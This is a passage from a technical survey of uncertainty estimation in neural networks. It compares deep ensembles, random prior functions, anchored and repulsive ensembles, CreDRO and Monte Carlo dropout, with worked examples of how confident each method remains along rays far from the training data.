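Their explanation starts from the labelled nodes. All members fit the labels there, so each member's deviation from the ensemble average is close to zero. Message passing also makes predictions change little between neighbours, and the deviations inherit this smoothness. A deviation that starts at zero and changes slowly cannot become large unless a node is poorly connected to the labelled ones. When all members fit the labels exactly, the total variance over the nodes satisfies

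total variance ≤ (ρ − E) / λ.

Here ρ is the average roughness of the members' predictions, measured by the sum of squared differences between neighbours, and E is the least roughness a function can have while fitting the labels. λ measures how strongly the graph connects the unlabelled nodes to the labelled ones.

For a chain of m unlabelled nodes between two labelled ones, λ = 2 − 2cos(π/(m + 1)). This is 0.098 for 9 nodes and 0.025 for 19, so the longer chain allows about four times as much total variance for the same surplus roughness. Distance from the labelled nodes therefore allows more disagreement but does not cause it. The largest gain, about 14%, came on a dataset where neighbours often have different values, so the predictions have to be rougher.

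The ensemble failed most clearly at predicting traffic speeds on a road network. Its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.39, barely better than a single network's 2.51 and worse than the 1.37 from a constant guess based on the training data. A Bayesian version of the graph network reached 1.32, and a Gaussian process designed for graphs reached 0.98. The Bayesian network's score shows that message passing does not by itself rule out useful uncertainty estimates, which training from different seeds failed to produce.

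### Different data instead of different seeds

A deep ensemble trains every member on the same data and varies only the random seed. In the two-dimensional linear model, all members learn a first weight of exactly 2, even if a different sample of training data would have given 1.7 or 2.3. The ensemble therefore shows no uncertainty about that weight, and its members disagree only about what the training data leave undetermined.

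*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Anchit Jain and Stephen Bates, measures how much this omission matters. It defines uncertainty in frequentist terms, as the variation that would appear if someone repeated the data collection and the training. To imitate new data, they used a form of the bootstrap that gives each training example a random weight. For CIFAR-10, they made 25 such versions of the training set and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each. This let them split the mutual information into one part from the seeds and one from the data. They proved that, under standard assumptions, the total approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the amount of data grows.

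The data contributed less variation than the seeds in all four tasks. The ratio of data variation to seed variation was 0.11 on CIFAR-10, 0.30 on ImageNet, 0.37 on a collection of news articles and 0.66 on photographs of skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced the seed variation well, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across test examples. Varying only the seed therefore captures most of the variation, but it misses a considerable part when the dataset is small.

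The theorem assumes that some setting of the network's weights describes the data exactly and that the data determine this setting. The authors acknowledge that neither assumption is realistic for deep networks. In the linear model, the second assumption fails in the unspanned directions, since no amount of data on the first axis determines the second weight. The experiments also used ordinary test examples, and the relative effects of seeds and data may differ far from the training data.

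Varying the data would not necessarily produce much more disagreement along a ray. If the first weight in the linear model had a standard deviation of 0.3 across samples, the slope ratio at 45° would fall from 4 to 3.4, and more than 99.9% of members would still predict class 1. On the first axis, the ratio would be 6.7 instead of infinite. New samples from the same source make the members learn slightly different things from the data, but provide no evidence for another class.

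*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that outline organs or other structures in medical scans. To estimate accuracy, many researchers divide their data into five folds and train five networks, each on four of the folds. They then reuse these networks as an ensemble. Of ten studies in the paper's survey that described their method as a deep ensemble, seven had in fact used networks trained on different folds.

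Kirscher and colleagues compared such fold ensembles with true deep ensembles on three datasets of MRI scans, CT scans and retinal photographs. Each deep ensemble had five members, all trained on the full training set. Both kinds of ensemble produced about equally accurate outlines. The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, with an average calibration error of 0.167 to 0.183, compared with 0.193 to 0.199 for the fold ensembles. The deep ensembles were also slightly better at identifying scans with poor outlines, but the differences were small and Kirscher and colleagues did not mark them as statistically significant.

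On two of the datasets, the fold ensembles' uncertainty matched the disagreement between human experts slightly better, so folds have some use for flagging ambiguous images, which is a different task from recognising unfamiliar ones. Each member of a fold ensemble also trains on a fifth less data, so it may be uncertain about a rare structure that the full dataset covers. Kirscher and colleagues also tested scans from other hospitals or with unusual cysts, and neither kind of ensemble was consistently better. One of these test groups had only four patients, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

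## Ensembles trained or designed to disagree

The members of a standard deep ensemble can agree far from the data because training shrinks or outweighs the random differences they started with. Some methods preserve those differences or create new ones by adding a fixed random function to each member, pulling each member's weights towards its own random target, pushing the members apart during training, or training each member on a different selection of examples.

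All these methods average the probabilities of ReLU networks, so the ensemble's confidence along almost any ray still tends to the largest share of members that vote for the same class. A wider spread of slopes can bring the votes closer to an even split but cannot guarantee one.

### Random prior functions

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each member a second network with random weights that training never changes. They call this second network a prior function. For member m, their procedure is to

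1. draw random starting weights θₘ for a trainable network f;
2. perturb the training data, for instance by resampling them;
3. draw a random prior network pₘ and freeze it;
4. adjust θₘ to minimise the loss of the two networks' sum.

For a classifier with cross-entropy loss ℓ, the objective is

minimise over θₘ: Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θₘ) + βpₘ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where β sets the scale of the prior function. Predictions also use the sum. On the training data, the trainable network has to compensate for the prior function in order to fit the labels. Elsewhere nothing forces it to, so differences between the prior functions can survive in the members' predictions.

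Linear regression shows why random starting weights alone may not be enough to make ensemble members disagree. If the loss includes any weight decay, it has a single minimum, so every fully trained member ends up there. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proved that such an ensemble represents no uncertainty. With suitably scaled priors and noise added to the training targets, the members instead become exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights given the data.

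He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended this idea to very wide networks trained with squared error. The starting function of an ordinary wide network lacks the variance that its hidden-layer weights would contribute in a matching Bayesian model. They added a fixed random function with the missing variance to each network. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member is a posterior sample, and they proved that the ensemble's predictions are more conservative than a standard ensemble's.

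Osband and colleagues tested prior functions in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In one task, a single sequence of up to 60 correct moves led to a reward, and every other sequence brought nothing or a small loss. Ensembles of 20 networks handled the longest versions only if they had prior functions. In another task, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, only ensembles with prior functions ever earned a positive reward among the methods compared. These results show that the members disagreed usefully about untried actions, but the experiments did not measure a classifier's confidence far from its training data.

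Dwaracherla and colleagues found the main benefit in joint predictions, which give probabilities for combinations of outcomes at several inputs. Confidence at a single input depends only on the averaged probabilities there, so it may not improve.

### Adding the prior's slope to the learned slope

A trainable network and its prior function, added together, form one larger ReLU network. In a two-class problem, let tₘ be the slope of the trainable network's logit gap in the last region of a ray, and qₘ that of the prior function. The member's slope is

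sₘ = tₘ + βqₘ,

and its sign decides the vote. Suppose the trainable networks have the slopes from the earlier example, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, which give a limiting confidence of 0.8. Prior slopes of −0.6, 0.4, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 with β = 1 change the sums to 0.2, 0.9, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2, and the limit falls to 0.6. But a different draw of 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 makes all five sums positive, and the limit rises to 1.

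In practice the two slopes are not independent, because the trainable network learns to offset the prior function on the training data, and part of this correction carries over to other inputs. We can calculate the effect exactly for the previous section's wide network with one training input. If the prior function has the same architecture and is β times as large as the network's starting function, adding the prior function multiplies the variance of the members' slopes by 1 + β² and leaves their mean unchanged.

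| Prior scale β | Limit at 0° from the training input | Limit at 45° | Limit at 90° | Chance that five members are unanimous at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 87% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 34% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 12% |

The limits apply to a very large ensemble. On the ray through the training input, the correction cancels the prior function, so all members agree for any β. On the other rays, a larger prior function brings the vote closer to an even split, but five members still have at least a 6% chance of all voting the same way.

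A large prior function also causes errors near the data. At β = 10, about 13% of members would misclassify an input that is just 10 degrees from the training input and belongs to the same class. The user therefore has to choose a β that balances low confidence far from the data against accuracy near it.

He and colleagues' construction gives limits of 0.88 at 45° and 0.59 at 90° in this example. These are the votes of exact posterior samples, so even correct Bayesian inference under this model leaves considerable confidence on a ray at 45° to the only training example.

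Prior functions have a clear advantage over random starting weights in long training runs. Weight decay shrinks the trainable weights that the data do not constrain, but it cannot shrink the prior function, whose weights are frozen. In the two-dimensional linear model, the second weight tends to βp₂ instead of zero, where p₂ is the prior function's second weight. The ensemble members therefore still differ in that direction after 100,000 steps.

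### Anchored ensembles

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, protect the free weights by changing the weight penalty. An anchored ensemble draws a random target, or anchor, for each weight of each member and pulls the weight towards it:

lossₘ = cross-entropy + (1/N) Σⱼ (θₘⱼ − aₘⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²).

Here N is the number of training examples, θₘⱼ is weight j of member m, and aₘⱼ is its anchor. The anchors come from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σⱼ and stay fixed during training. If all the anchors were zero, the penalty would be ordinary weight decay.

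A weight that does not affect the training predictions settles exactly at its anchor. Pearce and colleagues proved, for Gaussian distributions, that such weights keep the full spread of the prior, as Bayesian inference requires. In the linear example with σ = 0.5, the limiting vote share at 80° therefore stays at 0.76, whereas under weight decay it had risen to 0.97 after 20,000 steps. But at 45° practically all members still agree, and σ would have to exceed about 1.56 to bring the limit there below 0.9.

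Anchored ensembles generally understate the uncertainty of weights that the data constrain. If the data reduce a weight's variance to a quarter of its prior value, the variance across the anchored members is only a sixteenth of the prior value. The members' learned weights are therefore too similar, which keeps the learned part of the slope along a ray similar from member to member.

Pearce and colleagues measured how often different models gave a class at least 90% probability. They trained five-member ensembles of fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with either no weight penalty, a penalty pulling weights towards zero, or anchors.

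| Model | Accuracy | Training images | CIFAR-10 photographs | MNIST digits | Distorted clothing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, penalty towards zero | 86.8% | 0.660 | 0.143 | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.364 |
| Ensemble, no penalty | 89.0% | 0.733 | 0.301 | 0.104 | 0.364 | 0.045 |
| Ensemble, penalty towards zero | 87.8% | 0.634 | 0.115 | 0.072 | 0.342 | 0.143 |
| Ensemble, anchored | 88.0% | 0.631 | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.246 | 0.006 |

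The fairest comparison is between the anchored ensemble and the one with a penalty towards zero, since they were about equally confident on the training images. Anchoring reduced the share of confident predictions from 14.3% to 0.6% on noise and from 7.2% to 4.1% on digits. But on clothing from classes left out of training, the anchored ensemble was confident slightly more often (45.2% against 42.9%). Anchoring helped most on the inputs least like clothing, but the experiment did not test inputs scaled outwards, so its results do not show the limit along a ray. In the half-moons maps of Ulmer and Cinà, which extend further from the data, an anchored ensemble still had large areas of constant uncertainty.

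Osband and colleagues had less success with a penalty of this kind. They proved that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, pulling the weights towards a random draw and adding a prior function both give exact posterior samples, but the prior function worked far better in their reinforcement-learning experiments. They suggest that a penalty on the many weights of a deep network may control its outputs poorly. They also used each network's starting weights as its anchors, whereas Pearce and colleagues got better results by drawing the two separately.

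### Repulsive ensembles

Anchors and prior functions are drawn independently for each member, so two members can still end up alike by chance. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all members together and push similar ones apart. At each step, member m changes its weights by

wₘ ← wₘ + ε [∇ log p(wₘ | D) − Σₙ ∇k(wₘ, wₙ) / Σₙ k(wₘ, wₙ)].

The gradients are with respect to wₘ, and ε is the step size. The first term in the bracket improves the fit to the data D and includes the pull of the prior, much like ordinary training with weight decay. The second uses a similarity function such as

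k(w, w′) = exp(−‖w − w′‖² / h),

where h sets the range of the repulsion. The gradient of k points towards the other member, so subtracting it moves the two apart. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that as the number of members grows without bound, the ensemble converges to the Bayesian posterior. They offer no such guarantee for five or ten members.

Different weights can still encode the same function, so they also developed a version that compares the members' outputs. It applies the similarity function to their outputs on a batch of training inputs, then converts the resulting repulsion into weight changes. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists other methods that repel the members' internal features or their input gradients, which measure how the output changes with the input.

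Whether the ensemble repels outputs or weights matters along a ray. In the linear example, every training input lies on the first axis, so the outputs on the training data depend only on the first weight. Repelling those outputs therefore doesn't affect the second weight, while repelling the weights makes it vary more across members. If the networks have no biases, repulsion can change the class a member predicts along the ray through a training input only by making the member misclassify that input.

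Hidden units in a deep network usually affect outputs both near the data and elsewhere, so pushing the members' outputs apart at the training inputs can also change them in other places. In a two-dimensional classification problem, D'Angelo and Fortuin found that repelling outputs made the ensemble confident near the data and uncertain away from them, while standard ensembles and those with repelled weights remained overconfident. But the plot covers a limited area, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty persists farther away.

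The results on images were mixed. The table compares a standard ensemble with one version of each kind of repulsion. It gives the AUROC for predictive entropy and for a measure of the members' disagreement.

| Training data and OOD images | Measure | Standard ensemble | Repelled weights | Repelled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, with digits as OOD | AUROC, entropy | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
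| | AUROC, disagreement | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| | Accuracy | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD | AUROC, entropy | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.791 |
| | AUROC, disagreement | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
| | Accuracy | 85.6% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

On CIFAR-10, repelling the members' outputs made disagreement a better detector but entropy a worse one, and the standard ensemble's entropy was the best score overall. D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods improved on standard ensembles in accuracy and diversity, but on CIFAR-10 repelling outputs lowered accuracy. Among ensembles trained on clothing images, one whose members used different training settings detected digits about as well as the repulsive ones, with AUROCs of 0.968 and 0.981.

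### Members that assume different shifts

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that disagreement caused by random starts mostly reflects chance in training. Their method, CreDRO, trains each member for a different amount of change between the training and test data. It models this change by giving some training examples more weight. If no example can count more than 1/δ times its normal share, the worst case puts all the weight on the fraction δ of examples with the highest loss.

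A member with parameter δ therefore computes its loss on every example in a batch, keeps the fraction δ with the highest losses, and minimises their average. For M members, the fractions are evenly spaced:

δₘ = δ_G + (1 − δ_G)(m − 1)/(M − 1).

In a five-member ensemble with the default δ_G = 0.5 and batches of 128 examples, the members learn from the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples in each batch, respectively. The last member uses the whole batch, as in ordinary training.

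At test time, CreDRO scores uncertainty by the entropy difference of the members' credal set. The table gives AUROCs for five-member CreDRO and standard ensembles trained on CIFAR-10. It includes results for both entropy difference and mutual information for each kind of ensemble, to separate the effect of the score from the effect of CreDRO's training.

| OOD images | Standard training, mutual information | Standard training, entropy difference | CreDRO training, mutual information | CreDRO training, entropy difference |
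|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.924 | 0.938 | 0.953 | 0.966 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.891 | 0.904 | 0.903 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.894 | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0.914 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.923 | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.951 |
| ImageNet | 0.877 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.898 |

Both changes helped on every dataset. The training change contributed about twice as much as the scoring change on house numbers, but less on clothing. With 20 members, a standard ensemble using mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.948 on house numbers, and CreDRO reached 0.974.

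It is less clear that the different assumptions about shift caused the improvement. With δ_G = 0.9, all five members learn from at least 115 of the 128 examples, so their assumptions hardly differ, but the AUROC was still 0.961 on house numbers and unchanged on the other four collections. The last member of the 20-member ensemble should be an ordinary network. If the published accuracies follow the order of the formula, it classified 95.6% of test images correctly, while no member of the standard ensemble exceeded 94.5%. Some other difference in training may therefore have contributed.

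A control experiment supports CreDRO's choice of hard examples. Wang and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and compared CreDRO with a version that gave extra weight to random examples. On house numbers, CreDRO had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.887 for the random version and 0.874 for a standard ensemble with a credal score.

CreDRO has no special effect on weights that the training data don't constrain, because every member still learns from the same inputs. In the linear example, reweighting might give the five members first weights between 1 and 2. If weight decay has reduced their second weights to zero, their slopes on the ray at 45° lie between 0.7 and 1.4. All five then predict the same class, and the confidence tends to 1 along the ray.

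### When diversity hurts large classifiers

More disagreement can also make an ensemble worse at its main task. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, start from the identity

ensemble loss = average member loss − diversity,

where diversity is the amount by which averaging the probabilities lowers the loss. It is zero if all members make the same prediction. More diversity helps only if it does not raise the members' own losses by a larger amount.

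They trained 574 ensembles with four methods of encouraging or discouraging diversity. One of these minimises

ensemble loss + (1 + γ) × diversity.

With γ = 0, this is ordinary training of each member. A negative γ encourages diversity by reducing the penalty on it. Across all four methods, encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of three-member ensembles fell from 71.49% at γ = 0 to 71.10% at γ = −0.5 and 70.16% at γ = −0.9.

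Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the many confident, correct predictions that large networks make. If five members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.01. Lowering one member's probability to 0.5 creates diversity but raises the loss to 0.11. Diversity would help if it affected only the mistakes, but no one can identify future mistakes during training. In their tests, a standard ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which encouraging diversity produced strong disagreement.

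Using better members helped more than diversity, even when diversity did not make the members worse. Ensembles that mixed architectures were slightly better than single-architecture ensembles with equally good members. But the best ensembles combined the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions. This pattern also held on CINIC-10, which resembles CIFAR-10, and on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs.

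Defenders of the designed ensembles can answer that these experiments tested a different kind of diversity. Abe and colleagues exclude methods that act on weights, features or gradients, and name D'Angelo and Fortuin's work as an example. Prior functions and anchors also do not reward members for disagreeing about training examples. Anchoring lowered accuracy on the clothing data by one percentage point compared with no weight penalty, but did not lower it compared with a penalty towards zero. CreDRO's averaged predictions were 96.4% accurate, against 95.7% for a standard ensemble. The defence is weakest for repelled outputs, because this method does push predictions apart on the training data, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

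Abe and colleagues measured accuracy, likelihood and calibration on ordinary and moderately shifted data, but did not test how well the ensembles detect unrelated or distant inputs. A user who wants to reject such inputs might accept a small loss of accuracy. Abe and colleagues also found that encouraging disagreement can help large regression ensembles, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

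Accepting this drawback does not necessarily make the members disagree far from the training data. The objectives that Abe and colleagues tested encourage diversity on the training examples, where a member can become less confident without changing its predicted class. If the network has no biases, that member predicts the same class along the whole ray from the origin through that example, so the ensemble's confidence still tends to the same limit.

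## Why dropout masks tend to agree along a ray

Anchors, prior functions and repulsion all require several networks with their own weights. Monte Carlo dropout trains a single network, and its members differ only in which units a random mask switches off. Far from the data, they can predict different classes only if removing some units changes which class's logit has the largest slope along the ray.

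### The vote over all masks

A network with H units subject to dropout has 2ᴴ possible masks. If p is the dropout rate, the probability of switching off a unit, a mask that drops d units has probability pᵈ(1 − p)ᴴ⁻ᵈ. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, write the exact dropout prediction as a sum over all masks, each weighted by its probability. Far along a ray, this sum tends to a vote share, with each mask's vote weighted by its probability. A mask adds fixed class probabilities instead of a vote if it removes a whole layer or just the units whose activations grow along the ray, because only biases and other constants then remain.

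Suppose three units in the last hidden layer, A, B and C, grow along a ray in a two-class problem. They contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5 to the slope of the logit gap.

| Units kept | Slope | Winning class | Probability at p = 0.5 | Probability at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.512 |
| A, B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| A, C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| B, C | −0.2 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.128 |
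| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| C | −0.5 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| None | 0 | Neither | 0.125 | 0.008 |

At p = 0.5, the masks that predict class 1 have a total probability of 0.625. If the biases favour neither class, the empty mask adds half of its 0.125 probability, so the limiting confidence is 0.69. At p = 0.2, the limiting confidence is 0.84.

The empty mask matters here because only three units grow. If each unit is dropped with probability 0.5, the empty mask has a probability of about 0.001 with 10 growing units and about 10⁻³⁰ with 100. The probability depends on the number of units that grow along the particular ray, which can be much smaller than the width of the layer.

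### The slope ratio for dropout on the last hidden layer

Suppose that dropout applies only to the last hidden layer, so the layers below it are the same under every mask. In the last region of the ray, unit i has the activation αgᵢ + cᵢ, where gᵢ cannot be negative because a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number. If uᵢ is the unit's output weight for class 1 minus its output weight for class 2, the unit contributes dᵢ = gᵢuᵢ to the slope of the logit gap. A mask keeps each contribution with probability 1 − p, so the slope has

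mean (1 − p) Σ dᵢ and variance p(1 − p) Σ dᵢ².

The slope ratio is therefore

r = √((1 − p)/p) × Σ dᵢ / √(Σ dᵢ²).

Most software also divides the kept activations by 1 − p, but this rescales every slope equally, so it doesn't change any votes. If many units contribute and none dominates, the slopes are approximately Gaussian and the limiting confidence is Φ(|r|).

The mean gap and its spread again grow at the same rate, so their ratio does not depend on α. The growing spread in Gal and Ghahramani's regression experiment therefore does not imply that the masks' votes split more with distance.

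The following table gives the limit for 100 units whose contributions are equal in size, with p = 0.5.

| Units for class 1 | Units for class 2 | Slope ratio | Limiting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | practically 1 |
| 70 | 30 | 4 | 0.99997 |
| 60 | 40 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 45 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, every mask except the empty one predicts class 1. In the third row, by exact count, 97.2% of the masks predict class 1 and 1.8% predict class 2. The other 1% keep equal numbers of units from both sides, so their slope is zero. Few masks predict class 2, even though two-fifths of the units push towards it, because each mask sums over about 50 units and the minority rarely outweighs the majority.

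With the same 60–40 split, the ratio grows with the square root of the number of units. It is 0.6 for 10 units, 2 for 100 and 6.3 for 1,000, so dropout masks in a wide layer agree unless the contributions nearly cancel.

### Rate, placement and number of masks

A lower dropout rate raises the slope ratio through the factor √((1 − p)/p).

| Dropout rate | Factor | Limit with a 60–40 split | Limit with a 55–45 split |
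|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | practically 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.125 | 2.6 | practically 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.99997 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Practitioners often choose the dropout rate for accuracy, which can favour low values. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and uses 12.5%. The paper's network has dropout in many layers, so the table is only a rough guide to its behaviour. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) points out that good uncertainty estimates depend on calibrating settings such as the dropout rate.

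Very high dropout rates would make the masks disagree more but worsen the fit. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, a regression network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units began to underfit at a rate of 0.75 and did not converge at 0.9. The chapter recommends using large models, which can explain the data in more ways, with higher dropout rates. The higher rate is needed because, with a fixed split, ten times as many units multiply the slope ratio by 3.2, while raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 divides it by 3.

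Dropout in earlier layers adds further variation. Far along a ray the biases are negligible, so the contributions of the units in any one layer add up to the same total slope. Each layer has its own random mask, so the variances from different layers approximately add:

1/r² ≈ 1/r₁² + 1/r₂² + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the ratios that dropout in each layer would give alone. Two layers with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 1.4, which lowers the limit from 0.98 to 0.92. Adding a layer with a ratio of 10 to one with a ratio of 2 changes almost nothing. The approximation ignores the fact that removing a unit can switch later units on or off. Dropout on the input itself sets some coordinates to zero, so each mask sends the network along a different ray.

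Many users nevertheless apply dropout only to the last layer to save computation (*Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, 2021). They then compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last layer for each mask. Gillis and Trappenberg report that this improves on a single softmax but gives only part of the benefit of using dropout throughout the network, because all passes share the same features.

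More passes make the estimate of the limit more precise but do not change the limit. With a 60–40 split and p = 0.5, there is about a 79% chance that ten random masks all predict class 1, and the user then sees full confidence. With 100 masks the chance falls to about 10%, but the estimate is still close to 0.98.

### Why shared weights make masks alike

Two dropout masks of the same network keep many of the same units. If p is the dropout rate, each unit kept by the first mask is also kept by the second with probability 1 − p, and it makes the same contribution in both. Separately trained networks do not share units.

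To see how much this matters, suppose that training has left the behaviour on some ray entirely to chance, so that the contributions dᵢ are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero. The slopes of two masks then have a correlation of 1 − p, while those of two separately trained networks have a correlation of zero. A very large deep ensemble would split evenly and reach a confidence of 0.5. In a wide dropout network, the limiting confidence depends on the particular draw of contributions, and its average is

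1/2 + arctan(√((1 − p)/p)) / π.

If the slope of a logit difference along the ray is the sum of many independent, zero-mean contributions from hidden units, a random dropout mask gives it the same sign as the full network with probability about 0.75 at dropout rate p = 0.5 and 0.90 at p = 0.1. The contributions in one network rarely cancel exactly, and the remaining imbalance biases all its masks toward the same sign.

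Training with dropout also discourages disagreement directly. With squared error, the expected loss over random masks equals

(error of the average prediction)² + variance of the predictions across masks.

Each training step reduces the variance across masks on the training inputs, which a network can do by spreading a prediction over many units. With p = 0.5 and kept activations rescaled, the standard deviation of a logit gap of 10 across masks is 5 if 4 units contribute 2.5 each, but 1 if 100 units contribute 0.1 each. Members of a standard deep ensemble train separately, so their losses contain no term that penalizes variance across members.

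Scaled training inputs are therefore a hard case for dropout too. In a network without biases, the slope ratio along the ray equals the mean of the logit gap at the original input divided by its standard deviation across masks. Training makes this ratio large because it pushes the network to classify that input correctly under most masks.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, separated the effect of dropout masks from that of random starts in a small regression problem. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units on noisy samples of a curve, with a dropout rate of 0.15. Just outside the range of the data, uncertainty increased for a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network but stayed roughly constant for Monte Carlo dropout. Repeating the training from four random starts gave different average curves but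 a similar spread around each. Combining the predictions from different starts did increase the uncertainty outside the data, because the average curves diverged there.

The test inputs were close to the training range, so the experiment does not show the limit along a ray. The spread of a ReLU network's predictions across dropout masks would normally start to grow further out. But the result supports Gillis and Trappenberg's view that different masks produce highly correlated networks that stay near a single solution.

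### Is dropout Bayesian?

Gal and Ghahramani justify Monte Carlo dropout with variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior over the weights with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. For dropout, each distribution in the family comes from multiplying one weight vector by random masks, and the usual training searches for the best weight vector. If the approximation is good, disagreement between masks measures epistemic uncertainty.

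Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of a dropout network's predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. In *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task*, Yang and Yee (2023) summarise his point as a claim that dropout estimates risk instead of uncertainty. Risk here corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty.

Osband and colleagues later stated the objection as a lemma. Repeating the whole training set any number of times leaves the average loss unchanged, so training finds the same weights and the dropout distribution stays the same. They call the lemma somewhat contrived. It also assumes a fixed weight penalty, whereas the variational recipe reduces the penalty as the dataset grows. The weights could therefore change under that recipe, but a fixed dropout rate would not.

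Their simplest example estimates the mean of a random variable with a linear network of d units. The dropout prediction has mean μ and standard deviation

σ = μ√(p / (d(1 − p))).

With 100 units and p = 0.5, μ/σ is 10, the same ratio as for 100 units that all favour one class. If the estimated mean is 5, dropout therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.5, whether the data contain 100 measurements or 10,000. For measurements with a standard deviation of 1, the usual standard error would be 0.1 with 100 measurements and 0.01 with 10,000. The dropout spread also did not converge in a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units trained on increasing amounts of data.

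The fixed ratio can therefore make dropout too uncertain where data are plentiful. Along a ray it makes dropout too confident, because a ratio of 10 leaves almost no disagreement between masks even if there are no data in that direction.

Le Folgoc and colleagues criticise how dropout approximates the posterior. Its masks produce a finite set of weight vectors, namely the trained vector and copies of it with some entries set to zero, whatever the shape of the true posterior. In a regression test with ten weights, they listed all 1,024 masked functions and found that none equalled the true one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for dropout and ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations. According to *Variational Bayesian Dropout Pitfalls and Fixes*, the variational objective is also ill-defined, because a distribution concentrated on separate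 points is singular relative to the true posterior.

An infinite divergence does not by itself mean poor predictions. A five-member deep ensemble also consists of separate points, so its divergence would be infinite too. As a technical fix, Gal's thesis restricts the prior to the finitely many numbers a computer can represent, which makes both distributions discrete.

Le Folgoc and colleagues make the more practical criticism that dropout never fits the masks to the data. They suggest interpreting dropout as a different Bayesian model, with a prior that favours zero weights. In this model, training finds a single best weight vector, and the masks remain random draws from the prior.

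In the earlier two-dimensional linear model, for example, all training inputs lie on the first axis, the learned first weight is 2, and weight decay has reduced the second weight to zero. With input dropout at p = 0.5 and no bias, half of the masks keep the first input, and their probability for class 1 tends to 1 along any ray less than 90° from the first axis. The other half give each class a probability of 0.5. The limiting confidence is therefore 0.75 both on the first axis and at 80° to it. The ensemble whose members had random second weights gave limits of 1 and 0.76 in the same two directions. Dropout shows how much the prediction depends on the first input, which is the same in both directions, and adds no uncertainty about the second weight.

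### Tuning and learning the rate

The main reply to Osband's objection is that the rate should not be fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that a fixed rate is a defect, because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which eventually harms the fit. Users can search for a better rate by hand, but this is expensive for large models with a separate rate in each layer. Their method learns the rates during training by minimising

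average loss under random masks + (1/N) Σ [½l²(1 − p)‖M‖² − K·H(p)].

The sum runs over layers. N is the number of training examples, M is a layer's weight matrix, K is the layer's number of inputs, and l is a constant from the prior. H(p) is the entropy of a single on/off choice. It is largest at p = 0.5, so the entropy term pushes the rate towards 0.5, especially in large layers, but this effect shrinks as N grows. Gradient descent cannot differentiate through masks of exact zeros and ones, so during training the method replaces them with continuous values mostly near 0 or 1.

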